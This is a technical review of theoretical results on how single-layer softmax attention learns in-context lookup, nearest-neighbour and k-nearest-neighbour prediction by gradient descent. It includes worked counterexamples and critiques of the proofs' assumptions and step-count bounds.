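Attn_n is roughly 1/K of the attention that goes to wrong vectors, so the second expression is smaller than the first by about a factor of K. Li and colleagues describe B_{k,n} as trending downward overall but oscillating, because its sign depends on how f(v_k) and f(v_n) happen to be aligned. Attention to the wrong vectors would shrink even if their matches stayed at zero, since softmax weights sum to one and raising one score lowers the weight on the others.

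### A fast phase and a slow phase

If n_m is the number of copies of v_m in the prompt, the attention score of the correct vector is

Attn_k = 1 / (1 + Σ_{m≠k} (n_m/n_k) exp(B_{k,m} − A_k)).

At Q = 0, with equal numbers of copies, this score is 1/K. If K = 100 and the wrong matches stay at zero, the score rises from 0.01 to about 0.50 when A_k reaches log K ≈ 4.6, to about 0.99 at twice that value, and to about 0.9999 at three times. Raising A_k to a constant multiple of log K is therefore enough to reduce the remaining attention to any fixed power of 1/K, which is why log K appears in all the bounds.

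In the fast phase, Li and colleagues put the growth of A_k at about ηL²Δ²/K per step. The 1/K is the probability that the query is v_k. They count Attn_k and 1 − Attn_k as constants here, although Attn_k starts at only about 1/K. Since A_k has to reach the order of log K, the phase takes about

K log(K) / (ηL²Δ²)

steps. The corresponding phase in the linear proof of Huang and colleagues has K² in place of K, because they keep the extra factor of 1/K from the initial attention score. During the fast phase, the wrong matches move by at most about ηL²Δ²/K² per step, and they end it with a size of at most log(K)/K.

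The fast phase ends when the stray attention, 1 − Attn_k, is down to the order of δ. The growth of A_k depends on the square of that quantity, so it drops to about ηδ²L²Δ²/K per step. At this slower, steady rate, A_k needs about

K log(K/ε) / (ηδ²L²Δ²)

steps to reach the order of log(K/ε). By then, according to the proof, the stray attention is of order εδ.

The slow phase takes up almost all of this time. With K = 100, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.001, LΔ = 1 and η = 1, ignoring hidden constants, the fast phase takes about 460 steps and the slow phase about 921 million. The bound also gets worse as δ gets smaller, even though a smaller δ means the prompts cover the list more evenly. This is because the proof also uses δ for the stray attention left over from the fast phase, so a smaller δ means a smaller gradient throughout the slow phase.

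### Flat and sharp functions

Whether εδ is small enough depends on the size of the labels. Stray attention of εδ, multiplied by gaps of order LΔ, gives a squared error of order

ε² (LΔδ)².

This is at most of order ε² as long as LΔδ is at most of order 1. The proof therefore splits the tasks at a threshold for L, of order 1/(Δδ). Li and colleagues call functions with L below this threshold flat and those with L above it sharp.

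For flat functions, their first theorem states that the loss reaches order ε² within

T_flat = Θ( K log(K/ε) / (ηδ²L²Δ²) )

steps, which is the length of the slow phase. For sharp functions, the same number of steps leaves an error above the target, because the gaps between labels are so large. A further phase follows in which A_k grows by only about ηεδ²L²Δ²/K per step, slower by a factor of ε. The second theorem gives the total as

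T_sharp = Θ( K log(KLΔ/ε) / (ηεδ²L²Δ²) ).

The next table gives the values of both expressions for K = 100, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.001, Δ = 1 and η = 1, again without the hidden constants. For these values, the threshold is L = 1,000.

| L | Regime | Steps according to the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | flat | 921,000,000 |
| 10 | flat | 9,210,000 |
| 100 | flat | 92,100 |
| 1,000 | flat bound at the threshold | 921 |
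| 1,000 | sharp bound at the threshold | 161,000 |
| 10,000 | sharp | 1,840 |

Within each regime, a larger L means fewer steps. Li and colleagues explain that larger gaps make the labels of different vectors easier to tell apart, so each step provides a stronger signal. A larger distance Δ also reduces the number of steps. At the threshold, the bound on the number of steps jumps by a factor of about 175, mostly because of the additional 1/ε. This is an upper bound, so the jump need not appear in actual training.

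The table uses η = 1 throughout, which complicates the comparison. Li and colleagues point out that sharp functions produce large gradients and need smaller steps to keep training stable. A smaller η increases every count in proportion. They conclude that flat functions may converge faster when the target accuracy is high, while sharp functions converge much faster when L is far above 1/ε.

They present this dependence on L as the main new finding. They describe earlier work on training dynamics as concentrating on simpler tasks, such as linear regression and binary classification. The function class had no comparable effect on convergence times in that work. For instance, Huang and colleagues fix the variance of the labels at 1, so the size of the labels doesn't appear in their bound for the linear case.

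### New functions at test time

By a further proposition, the stray attention for every query v_k is at most of order ε once the loss is of order ε². The squared error on any function in the class is therefore at most of order ε², whether or not that function appeared in training.

The guarantee extends easily from functions seen in training to new ones because the attention scores depend only on the inputs. It also holds for each function separately, so it is stronger than a guarantee on the average error, which Zhang and colleagues use in their definition.

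Once the layer has finished training, only the upper limit on the gaps matters, so degenerate functions are not a problem. On a constant function, for example, the prediction is exactly right whatever the attention scores are, because they add up to one. A new function with larger gaps than the training functions is harder to predict. If all the gaps double, the error doubles and the squared error quadruples.

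A new function can have any values on v_1 to v_K within the limits, but the inputs still have to come from this list.

### Experiments with exponential functions

Li and colleagues compared these predictions with training runs on a small transformer. In one set of experiments, the tasks were exponential functions f(x) = c·exp(x + 0.5). For each task, they drew c from a uniform distribution with lower limit L, so a larger L meant larger labels. There were K = 4 input vectors in 15 dimensions, with Δ = 3, and each prompt contained N = 100 examples. The transformer was trained on 300 prompts for 400 epochs.

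They chose L = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 to represent flat functions and L = 1, 1.5 and 2 to represent sharp ones. For one value from each group, they describe the course of the loss in detail:

| L | Early in training | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 1.0 by epoch 40 | steady decline | near 0 by epoch 250 |
| 1 | about 0.6 by epoch 30 | about 0.1 by epoch 110 | near 0 by epoch 200 |

With L = 0.1, the loss fell quickly and then steadily, which matches the fast and slow phases. With L = 1, it went through three stages, consistent with the additional phase for sharp functions. The attention scores followed the same pattern. When the query was v_1, the share of attention on copies of v_1 rose towards 1 as the loss fell. Among the flat functions, convergence was faster for larger L, as the theorem predicts.

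The network in these runs has more parts than the layer in the theorems. Besides one attention head, it has a feed-forward network with ReLU activations, layer normalisation (which rescales the entries of each column to a standard mean and spread), and a linear output layer. These parts can change the prediction after the attention step, so a falling loss alone does not show that the attention layer has learned to look up the matching label. The attention scores are better evidence because they measure the predicted mechanism directly.

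The tasks were also easier than the theory allows for. Only c changed between functions, so they were all multiples of a single function. A network that had learned the fixed ratios between the four labels could work out the answer from any one example, without finding a copy of the query. The rising attention scores suggest that this network did use the copies, but the runs don't show how it would perform on functions that rank the inputs differently.

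The runs also do not locate the threshold between flat and sharp functions. With four equally likely vectors and 100 examples, the share of each vector has a standard deviation of about 0.043. A tolerance of three standard deviations gives δ ≈ 0.13 and, with Δ = 3, a threshold of about 2.6, which is above all six values of L. For the threshold to lie between 0.4 and 1, δ would have to be between 0.33 and 0.83, which is more than the expected share of 0.25. The constant factors that the theorem omits could explain the difference, but without them the theorem cannot be used to predict which of the six values should count as sharp.

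## How far does the proof for Lipschitz functions reach?

Li and colleagues state their theorems for a very broad class of functions and inputs that need not be perpendicular, but small cases show that the argument needs stronger assumptions. The calculations below, which are not from their paper, apply its model and gradient formulas to examples simple enough to work out by hand.

### Lookup and interpolation

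Because all inputs come from the list v_1 to v_K, each task is a table of K numbers, and the layer only has to look up the entry for the query. The theorems don't cover interpolation, the harder problem of estimating the function at an input that the prompt does not contain.

Suppose the listed vectors are orthonormal and the query is u = (v_1 + v_2)/√2, which points midway between the first two. If the training tasks treated all the vectors alike, the trained layer matches u equally well with v_1 and v_2 and predicts the average of their labels. The hidden function's value at u can be quite different from this average. Since u is about 0.77 away from both vectors, the Lipschitz condition limits the error to about 0.77L, and further training does not lower this bound.

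Smoothness matters more in the setting of Collins and colleagues. Their attention layer learns a window around the query, and the window is wider when the pretraining tasks have a smaller Lipschitz constant L. L therefore affects which weights are best, whereas for lookup it affects only the training time.

Li and colleagues ran one experiment with continuous inputs. The tasks were random quadratic functions of 30 Gaussian inputs, with 500 prompts of 150 examples each. The loss fell faster for larger L. But each function has 495 coefficients, which 150 examples can't determine. On new functions, even the best possible method would have an average squared error of at least two-thirds of the mean squared label. If the loss came close to zero, the network had memorised its training prompts.

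### Inputs that are not perpendicular

Let G be the K × K matrix of inner products between the listed vectors, and arrange the matches v_n·Q v_m in a matrix of the same size. One step of gradient descent changes the matrix of matches by

η G M G, with M_nm = E[ 1{x_query = v_m} (f(v_m) − ŷ) Attn_n (f(v_n) − ŷ) ].

For every pair of vectors v_n and v_m, the step adds the matrix M_nm v_n v_mᵀ to Q. To compute the new matches, we multiply each of these matrices by a listed vector on each side, which produces the two factors of G.

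If the vectors are orthonormal, G is the identity and the change is ηM. These are the formulas in Li and colleagues' second lemma. In the proof, they keep only the prompts whose query is v_k and only the examples equal to the vector whose match they are tracking. Dropping the other terms is valid when all the other inner products are zero, but their setting only requires the distances between vectors to be of order Δ.

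The lemma extends to one useful case where the vectors are not orthonormal. Suppose all the vectors have the same length, every pair is exactly Δ apart, and the tasks are symmetric in the vectors. Then GMG = (Δ⁴/4)M, so the matches move in the directions the lemma gives, but at a different speed. When the effect of Δ on the labels is included, the speed grows as L²Δ⁶ instead of L²Δ². For Δ = 3, the value in the main experiments, the extra factor of Δ⁴/4 is about 20.

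When the distances between the vectors differ, even the directions of the pushes can be wrong. An example is three equally likely vectors in the plane, v_1 = (0.8, 0.6), v_2 = (0, 1) and v_3 = (0, −1). Each has length 1, and the distances between them are 0.89, 1.79 and 2. The labels are uncorrelated with variance 1, the prompts are very long and Q = 0. The table shows the pushes on the matches for the query v_1, leaving out the step size.

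| Formula | Match with v_1 | Match with v_2 | Match with v_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, as in the second lemma | +0.074 | −0.037 | −0.037 |
| GMG, the actual change | +0.154 | +0.178 | −0.178 |

The first step strengthens the match with v_2 more than the match with v_1, so the query's attention shifts mostly toward the wrong vector. Later steps may correct this. Suitable weights exist, since a large multiple of the identity matrix performs the lookup for any list of vectors of equal length, but the proof doesn't show that gradient descent reaches such weights.

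If the lengths can differ too, a condition on distances alone does not guarantee that lookup is possible. For example, if the list consists of K − 1 orthonormal vectors and the zero vector, all distances are 1 or √2. But when the query is the zero vector, every match is zero whatever Q is, so the layer always predicts the average label.

### Tasks that give no signal

Even with orthonormal inputs, the proof's assumptions about the tasks are not sufficient. Let K = 3, and suppose every training function has the values (0, a, −a) on v_1, v_2 and v_3, where a may vary between prompts. The gaps between labels are a, a and 2a, so these functions are non-degenerate.

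At Q = 0, each vector in a long prompt gets a third of the attention, so the prediction is (0 + a − a)/3 = 0, which is already correct for the query v_1. Every push for this query contains the factor f(v_1) − ŷ, so they are all zero. Because the vectors are orthonormal, training on the other two queries does not affect this one, and its attention stays uniform throughout training.

The difference f(v_1) − ŷ is a weighted sum of signed gaps, and in this example the gaps a and −a cancel. The second lemma still gives a positive push because it replaces the difference with a typical size, (1 − Attn_1)LΔ.

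For a new function with values (0, a, a), the layer predicts 2a/3 for the query v_1 when the correct answer is 0. This function is degenerate because two of its values are equal, but the layer is also off by a on (0, a, 2a), whose gaps are the same sizes as those of the training functions. The training loss for the query v_1 was zero from the start, so a low loss does not imply that the layer has learned to look up the answer.

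Finite prompts do provide a weak signal, because the counts of v_2 and v_3 are rarely equal, which shifts the average label slightly. The push on the correct match is about 2a²/(27N). With a = 1 and N = 1,000, this is 0.00007, whereas the lemma's expression gives about 0.2 with its hidden constant set to 1 and LΔ = 2. The signal weakens as N grows, but the step counts in the theorems do not depend on N.

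The condition is also harder to meet for long lists. If K labels all lie within a range of LΔ, two of them must be within LΔ/(K − 1) of each other. With K = 100, the smallest gap is at most 1/99 of the largest. So for large K, the gaps cannot all be of order LΔ with a constant independent of K. The theorems require K to be at least of order 1/ε, so at high accuracy no function meets the condition as the proof uses it.

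Putting the condition on the task distribution instead of on each function repairs the lemma. Suppose the values f(v_1) to f(v_K) are uncorrelated, though not necessarily independent, and have the same mean and the same variance s². The shared mean drops out because the attention scores add up to one. In a given prompt, the expected squared error for the query v_k is then s² times the error formula E_k from the linear case, which puts it between s²(1 − Attn_k)² and twice that amount. Errors from the other vectors can't cancel on average, and the lemma's formula for the correct match holds with s² in place of L²Δ².

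Shuffling the labels also works. If each prompt assigns the numbers 0, a and −a to the three vectors in random order, v_1 no longer always has the middle label, so gradient descent can lower the loss by training the model to find copies of v_1 in the prompt.

Huang and colleagues assume orthonormal inputs and uncorrelated labels. Any function agrees with a linear one on orthonormal inputs, so their theorem already covers nonlinear functions whose labels are uncorrelated. The repaired argument extends the theorem slightly, to labels with a shared nonzero mean and to shuffled labels.

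### Rescaling the labels

Li and colleagues present the change at L of order 1/(Δδ) as a phase transition in the training dynamics. The layer's prediction is a weighted average of the labels, so it is linear in them. Multiplying every label by c therefore multiplies every error by c and every gradient by c². A run with the larger labels and step size η passes through the same matrices Q as a run with the original labels and step size ηc².

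Multiplying the labels by c also multiplies L by c, so rescaling the labels lets us apply the theorem for flat functions to sharp ones. If K = 100, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.001, Δ = 1 and η = 1, the threshold between flat and sharp is L = 1,000, ignoring constant factors. For L = 2,000, the theorem for sharp functions allows about 42,000 steps.

If all the labels are halved, L becomes 1,000, the equivalent step size becomes 4, and the target ε becomes 0.005. This run has the same weights at every step as the original, and the flat theorem allows it about 248 steps. The theorem requires a list twice as long, but that difference is within the constant factors.

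Both numbers are upper bounds, so they don't contradict each other. But if the flat theorem is right, training just above the threshold has no extra slow phase, and the larger bound comes from how the proof counts steps.

The sharp proof also has gaps. In the extra phase, the growth of the correct match depends on the square of the stray attention εδ. The proof calculates a growth rate proportional to ε², but the lemma it is proving has ε. The bound on the stray attention is of order εδ at both the start and the end of this phase. The last step then drops the factor L²Δ² to conclude that the loss is small. With L = 10,000 and the other values as above, stray attention of εδ would give a squared error of about 0.01, a hundred times the target of 0.0001.

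The remaining dependence on L comes mostly from the units of the labels. If the step size is proportional to 1/L², the number of steps needed for a given relative accuracy doesn't depend on L. With a fixed step size, larger labels speed up training just as larger steps would. Larger labels also make a fixed absolute accuracy target stricter in relative terms.

The experiments do not show the predicted scaling. Under the theorem, the duration of the fast phase is proportional to 1/L², so raising L from 0.1 to 1 should make it about 100 times shorter. In the reported runs, the initial drop ended at about epoch 40 for L = 0.1 and epoch 30 for L = 1. An adaptive optimiser or smaller steps for larger L could explain this difference from the prediction, but either would also hide the effect the theorem describes.

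It is also unclear which tasks these runs used. One version of the paper gives the exponential functions and another gives cosines, f(x) = (L/c) cos(cx), with the same loss figures. The constant c is random in the text but fixed at 0.5 in the list of settings, and a fixed c would make every task with a given L the same function. With c = 0.5 and L = 0.1, the cosine labels would lie between −0.2 and 0.2, so always answering zero would give a squared error of at most 0.04, but the reported loss at epoch 40 is about 1.0. If the tasks were cosines, most of that loss must have come from something other than attention to the wrong labels, such as the network's untrained output layer.

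### How many steps training takes

The step counts depend on two approximations in the proof, one at the start of training and one at the end. The first treats Attn_k as a constant, which overstates the first update toward the correct match by a factor of about K.

The proof keeps the growth rate fixed at ηδ²L²Δ²/K throughout the slow phase. That would be correct if the stray attention stayed at about δ, but the phase is meant to reduce it to εδ. The growth rate scales with the square of the stray attention, so by the end it should be about ε² times its initial value. The proof gets a training time that depends only logarithmically on accuracy because it keeps this rate fixed.

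The repaired setting allows an almost exact count. Take orthonormal inputs with equal probabilities, very long prompts, uncorrelated labels of variance s² and small steps. Write a for the attention on the correct vector. All queries behave alike, and for large K,

da/dt ≈ (ηs²/K) a² (1 − a)³.

The push on the correct match contributes a(1 − a)². The remaining a(1 − a) is how strongly a softmax score responds to a change in its match. Starting from a = 1/K, the time until the stray attention 1 − a has fallen to a small value r is approximately

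K²/(ηs²) + K/(2ηs²r²).

The squared error is then about s²r². If we set this equal to ε², the second term becomes K/(2ηε²), which does not depend on s. So the size of the labels affects the early part of training but not the leading term of the later part.

For K = 100, ε = 0.01 and η = 1, solving the equation without dropping smaller terms gives these counts:

| Label size s | Steps until half the attention is correct | Steps until the squared error is ε² |
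|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,130,000 | 1,830,000 |
| 1 | 11,300 | 522,000 |
| 10 | 113 | 492,000 |

As Li and colleagues say, larger labels make the first stage far shorter, but no threshold appears, and for s above 1 the total length hardly changes.

Much of their qualitative picture holds in this setting. The correct match rises at every step, quickly at first and then slowly. The trained layer also works for any new table of labels of similar size. The wrong matches fall steadily, without the oscillation that Li and colleagues describe. Individual prompts can push a wrong match up or down, but gradient descent on the population loss uses only the average.

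The flat theorem's bound is too small near its threshold. If LΔ = 1/δ, the bound reduces to K log(K/ε)/η, or 921/η for K = 100 and ε = 0.01. With s of the same order as LΔ and a step size small enough for the equation to apply, training actually takes about 500,000/η steps. The ratio of the actual number to the bound grows roughly as 1/ε², so a constant factor cannot account for the gap.

For labels with LΔ = 1, the bound is more realistic, but its dependence on accuracy is easy to misread. The logarithm suggests that extra accuracy is cheap. However, the theorem requires K to be at least of order 1/ε and N of order K³, and the proof treats N divided by the number of copies of v_k, which is about K, as being of order 1/δ. Setting K = 1/ε and δ = 1/K turns the bound into

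2 log(1/ε) / (ηε³).

Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 then multiplies the number of steps by 1,500, whereas the formula gives an increase of only 25% if K and δ are held fixed. Under the same choices, the equation for a gives about 1/(2ηε³) steps, the same power of ε without the logarithm. The bound of Huang and colleagues also grows as log(1/ε)/ε³ when K = 1/ε and their target loss is ε².

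## What is proved when the inputs vary continuously?

When inputs vary continuously, the query almost never exactly matches an example in the prompt, so the layer can't rely on looking up a match as it could with a finite list of inputs. At best, it can return the label of the closest example or average the labels of several close ones. Gradient descent provably learns to return the closest example's label, and with intermediate steps it also learns to take a vote among several neighbours. For averaging, the theory describes only the best weights, not whether gradient descent finds them.

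### From softmax to the nearest neighbour

If all inputs have length 1 and Q = αI, the match between example i and the query is αs_i, where s_i = x_i·x_query is the cosine of the angle between them. The nearest example has the largest s_i, and any other example j gets exp(−α(s_nearest − s_j)) times as much attention as the nearest one. As α grows, this factor goes to zero and the prediction approaches the nearest example's label.

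For example, the query could be at 0° on the unit circle and four examples at 20°, −50°, 120° and 160°, with labels 1, −1, −1 and 1. The cosines of the four angles are 0.94, 0.64, −0.50 and −0.94.

| α | Prediction with the query's column masked | Prediction without the mask |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

Without the mask, the prediction improves at first, then falls back to zero as attention shifts to the query's own placeholder label. The training theorems below keep the query's column, so the weights must also suppress it.

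The required α depends on the gap between the two largest cosines, which is 0.30 here. A gap of 0.003 would require an α about 100 times as large. Near-ties like this are rare, but they determine how training behaves in its late stages.

*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) describes the same layer as one step of gradient descent on a function that starts at zero, using a Gaussian kernel. The softmax denominator acts as a step size that depends on where the query lies relative to the examples. At α = 50, the kernel value for the example at 20° is 0.05, so a fixed step size of 1 would give a prediction of 0.05. The denominator scales the prediction up to 1.

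Boursier and Boyer find that softmax attention behaves like linear attention on long prompts with Gaussian inputs. This does not conflict with the results above, because Boursier and Boyer lengthen the prompt while Q stays bounded, whereas the nearest-neighbour limit fixes the prompt length and lets Q grow.

### Training on the nearest label

In *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) draw the inputs and the query independently and uniformly from the unit sphere in d dimensions. In the simplest case their assumptions cover, a fair coin flip, independent of the inputs, sets each label to 1 or −1. The model must output the label of the example nearest to the query.

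The target is therefore a retrieval rule. Coin flips don't follow any smooth function, and one example's label carries no information about another's. Given the inputs, the expected squared error is

(1 − Attn_nearest)² + Σ_{j≠nearest} Attn_j²,

where the sum runs over the other examples. This has the same form as the error for linear tasks on a finite list. Any attention to a second example raises the error, however close that example is. With a smooth function, nearby labels would be similar, and averaging them could reduce noise.

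The random labels make the analysis easier, but they also limit what the theorem shows. Gradient descent learns to imitate the nearest-neighbour rule, which was already used to produce its training targets. If the query's target were instead an independent coin flip, the best prediction would be zero.

Each column of the prompt has an extra entry, which is 1 for the query and 0 for the examples. The value matrix is frozen, and the key-query matrix W, which now covers the labels and the extra entry too, has (d + 2)² entries. All of them start at zero except the one that multiplies the query's extra entry by itself, which starts at −σ. During training, W keeps the form

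W = diag(ξ_1 I, 0, −ξ_2),

so only two numbers change. The first, ξ_1, plays the role of α, and the second, ξ_2, lowers the query's match with itself from ξ_1 to ξ_1 − ξ_2.

The negative starting value works as a soft mask on the query's own column. Among other conditions, σ must exceed 2 log(Nd), which is about 10.6 for N = 20 and d = 10. At that value, the column starts with about a millionth of the attention. The exact threshold is unclear because one term in the printed condition is the logarithm of a negative number. The theorem states that the population loss converges to zero if σ is large enough and N is at least of order √d log d.

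One step of the proof does not hold for large ξ_1. To show that ξ_1 stays below 7/15 of ξ_2, Li, Cao and colleagues bound the growth of ξ_1 by a quantity that shrinks exponentially as ξ_1 increases. But training on a prompt where two cosines differ by a small gap g still increases ξ_1, at a rate of order g·exp(−2ξ_1 g). Averaged over prompts, where the gap can be arbitrarily small, this rate is of order 1/ξ_1², so ξ_1 eventually grows faster than the bound allows. The conclusion may well still hold, since the later k-nearest-neighbour proof shows convergence to zero loss in a closely related setting without this bound. There, the corresponding ratio tends to 1/2, slightly above 7/15.

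### Test prompts from another distribution

A second theorem covers test prompts whose inputs lie on the sphere and whose labels are at most R in size. Labels and inputs may depend on each other in any way. After T training steps, the mean squared difference between the prediction and the nearest label is at most of order

R²N² T^(−cδ) + R² P(margin below δ),

for whichever δ makes the bound smallest. The margin is at least δ if every example whose label differs from the nearest one is farther from the query by at least δ in squared distance. The constant c stands for an unspecified polynomial in N and d. A squared-distance margin of δ means a gap of δ/2 between cosines, so each wrong label gets at most exp(−ξ_1 δ/2) times the attention of the nearest example.

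For integer labels between 1 and M, a corollary states that rounding the prediction gives exactly the nearest label after about log(MN)/δ steps, up to a factor that depends on N and d. But the theorem's bound gives that expression for log T, where T is the number of steps, so T grows as a power of MN, with an exponent proportional to 1/δ.

The labels in a test prompt can come from a smooth function f, but the guarantee is still about predicting the nearest example's label, not f(x_query). If f has Lipschitz constant L, the two can differ by up to L times the distance from x_query to the nearest example. In 10 dimensions, halving the typical distance, once it is small, takes about 2⁹ = 512 times as many examples. If the labels are noisy, the layer also copies the noise in the nearest example's label, and a longer prompt doesn't reduce that noise.

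In experiments, Li, Cao and colleagues started from random Gaussian weights and used stochastic gradient descent, with 16 to 64 examples in 8 or 16 dimensions. The training loss still converged, so the special start seems to be needed only for the proof. Their error on shifted test data fell much faster than the training loss, but each test query was an exact copy of one of the examples, and the other examples were at a squared distance of at least 0.1 from it. The test is therefore a lookup, much like the finite-list problem.

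### Why one pass cannot take a vote

The k-nearest-neighbour rule, or k-NN, takes a majority vote among the labels of the k closest examples. *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction* (Wu and Cao, 2026) proves that one attention layer cannot implement this rule in a single pass for any odd k from 3 to N − 2. For any choice of key-query and value matrices, the layer predicts the wrong sign on at least one prompt in which the examples' distances to the query are clearly separated.

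The smallest case, with k = 3 and N = 5, contains the whole idea. Place the examples along an arc that starts at the query, so that only their distances matter. The softmax denominator is positive and cannot change the sign of the output, which is therefore the sign of

A + b_1 y_1 + … + b_5 y_5.

Here A does not depend on the labels. The influence b_i of an example's label depends on that example's own distance and place in the prompt, but not on where the other examples are.

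Call the three nearest examples u, v and w, with u the closest. If v and w have the same label and u has the opposite one, the majority vote gives the label of v and w. For the layer to output that label for both choices of sign, b_v + b_w must be greater than b_u.

Suppose these three stay where they are and the other two examples move closer to the query than u. Then u is the third nearest, and v and w no longer count in the vote. If the two closest examples have opposite labels, u decides the result, even when v and w both have the opposite label to u. So b_u has to be greater than b_v + b_w, which contradicts the first requirement. The contradiction arises because the vote depends on each example's rank, while one pass of attention can use only its distance.

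The proposition does not bound how often a single pass fails, but Wu and Cao tested this experimentally. They trained separate models to predict the combined result of the k nearest examples in one pass, using 40 examples in 10 dimensions. Accuracy was 74.7% for k = 3 and 68.8% for k = 5. With random labels, always returning the nearest example's label would score 75% and 68.75%, and the trained models did this almost every time. Using four attention heads or two layers made almost no difference.

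### Select, mask and repeat

The same layer can take the vote if it runs k times and adds each output to its own input, a procedure known as chain of thought. Wu and Cao give every column a position vector with a single nonzero entry, 1 or −1, in a place that no other column uses. They assign the places and signs at random for each prompt. The construction uses

W = diag(αI, 0, βI), with α large and β ≈ −2α,

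and a value matrix that copies labels and position vectors but not inputs.

On the first pass, the layer attends to the nearest example and adds that example's label and position vector to a copy of the query's column. The result is a new column that serves as the query on the next pass. Because this column contains the selected example's position vector, that example's match with it falls by 2α, so the layer selects the next nearest example. After k passes, the label entry holds the sum of the k nearest labels, and the sign of that sum is their majority vote.

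The table applies this to the four examples above, with k = 3. All matches are divided by α.

| Pass | Match at 20° | Match at −50° | Match at 120° | Match at 160° | Best match among query and added columns | Sum of labels after the pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.64 | −0.50 | −0.94 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1.06 | 0.64 | −0.50 | −0.94 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | −1.06 | −1.36 | −0.50 | −0.94 | −1 | −1 |

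The vote gives −1, although the nearest label is 1. The factor of 2 works because cosines lie between −1 and 1. Examples the layer has not yet selected stay above −1, while selected examples and added columns are at −1 or below. A stronger penalty, such as β = −3α, would also separate the two groups.

With finite weights, the result is correct for all prompts whose distances are separated by at least γ if α is large enough, β/α is close enough to −2, and the sum of the labels is nonzero. A separation of γ in distance may be as small as γ²/2 in cosine, so α may have to grow roughly as 1/γ².

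### Gradient descent from zero

Wu and Cao prove that gradient descent finds this pattern without a negative starting value. Training starts from W = 0 and keeps the value matrix fixed at the one used in the construction. The loss covers only the first pass, but its target includes both the label and the position vector of the nearest example, so the training signal also identifies which example to retrieve.

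The inputs are again uniform on the sphere. The labels are 1 or −1, uncorrelated given the inputs, and their distribution does not change if all labels flip or all inputs rotate together. If d ≥ 2, N is at least of order √d and the step size is at most of order N⁻², then

W = diag(αI, 0, βI) at every step, with α → ∞, β → −∞ and β/α → −2,

and the population loss converges to zero. In the detailed proof, N must be at least 100√d and the step size at most 1/(840(N + 1)²). For d = 10, that means at least 317 examples and a step size of about 10⁻⁸. The main experiments used 20 examples and a step size of 1.

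Only two numbers change because of symmetry. Rotating all the inputs and the query together leaves every cosine unchanged, so no direction has a special role in the loss. The zero matrix is unchanged by any rotation, and each gradient step preserves that property. The only d × d matrices unchanged by every rotation and reflection are multiples of I. Similarly, permuting the position vectors and flipping their signs restricts their block of W to βI, and the blocks that link inputs, labels and positions stay at zero.

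The remaining entry links labels to labels. It has no effect on the first pass because the query's label is zero, so it doesn't change either. For d = 10 and N = 20, these symmetries reduce 1,024 weights to two. The reduction doesn't hold exactly with a random start or unevenly distributed inputs.

The loss can then be written in terms of the attention scores as

E[(1 − Attn_nearest)² + Σ_{j≠nearest} Attn_j² + ½ Attn_query²],

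where the sum again runs over the other examples. At the zero start, the query's column has as much attention as any example. The first step always lowers β, but α is pulled in two directions, because a larger α strengthens the match with the nearest example and also the query's match with itself. Differentiating the loss at W = 0 shows that α rises if the nearest example's cosine is on average above about 1/(2N). Cosines between random points on the sphere are typically of size 1/√d, which explains why N has to be at least of order √d.

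Two opposing effects determine the limiting ratio. When −β/α is below 2, rare prompts in which every example lies so far from the query that the query's own column receives the most attention still lower β. Above 2, the updates to β become exponentially small, while near-ties between examples continue to raise α.

When the ratio is below 2, the pull toward 2 can be very weak. With 20 examples, all of them lie in the hemisphere opposite the query in only about one in a million prompts. A ratio of 1 would therefore already suppress the query's column in almost every prompt, and the ratio is exactly 2 only in the limit.

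The theorem gives no convergence rate, but a rough calculation suggests that convergence is slow if d is at least 3. The two best cosines are within 1/α of each other with probability of order 1/α. Attention remains split in those prompts, so the loss also falls as 1/α. The slope of the loss with respect to α is of order 1/α², so α grows as the cube root of the number of steps. Reducing the loss by a factor of ten would then take about 1,000 times as many steps.

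The loss covers only one retrieval, so the same trained weights work for every k, which the user sets by choosing the number of passes. As training continues, the probability of a wrong vote tends to zero for any distribution of prompts on the sphere with labels of 1 or −1, as long as there are no ties in distance and no example is exactly opposite the query.

With 40 examples, the repeated procedure reached 99.8% accuracy for k = 3 and 98.3% for k = 5. When Wu and Cao also trained the value matrix from a random start, both matrices still came close to the construction. Freezing the value matrix therefore seems to matter mainly for the proof.

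### The best width for noisy functions

If the labels are noisy values of a smooth function, an ever-larger α is no longer the best choice. Collins and colleagues analyse this case for a masked softmax layer on the sphere. In one of their task distributions, the functions are

f(x) = l_1 max(w·x, 0) + l_2 max(−w·x, 0) + b,

where w is a random direction and the other coefficients are uniform between −L and L. The labels have noise of variance τ², and the target is the noiseless value f(x_query).

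They prove that every minimiser of the population loss is a multiple of the identity, Q = αI, when the inputs are uniform on the sphere. With Λ = NL²/τ², and up to constants that depend on d, the size of α is between

Λ^(1/(d+2)) and Λ^(2/(d+2)).

The result covers noise between order N^(−d/2) and order NL². Steeper functions and longer prompts favour a narrower window, and more noise favours a wider one. For d = 5, N = 20, L = 1 and τ = 0.01, the two bounds are about 6 and 33. Making the functions ten times steeper raises them only to about 11 and 122. Similar bounds, with different exponents, hold for linear functions with a constant term.

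A layer with these weights has an error of at most order L²/Λ^(1/(d+2)) on any function with Lipschitz constant L, even if its shape differs from that of the training functions. Collins and colleagues also prove lower bounds on the error for test functions with a different constant L′, and conclude that good predictions require a matching constant. But for steeper functions, the lower bound exceeds the guarantee for matched functions only if L′ is more than Λ^(1/(2(d+2))) times L. That factor is about 2.4 in the example, so the theorem doesn't show that predictions are worse for functions that are only slightly steeper.

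The window can also have a different width in each direction. For linear functions that depend only on a shared subspace, the best Q within a restricted set of matrices ignores the other directions. The proof requires either noiseless labels or prompts with two examples. In experiments, softmax attention also learned the shared subspace for quadratic and cosine functions.

All these theorems are about minimisers. The evidence on training comes from experiments with Adam, an adaptive version of gradient descent. In one experiment, the size of Q increased with L, and it grew faster with longer prompts and more slowly with more noise. In another, the test tasks were cosine functions with L = 1. A layer trained on linear functions with L = 1 predicted them well, while layers trained on cosines with L = 0.1 or L = 10 did much worse.

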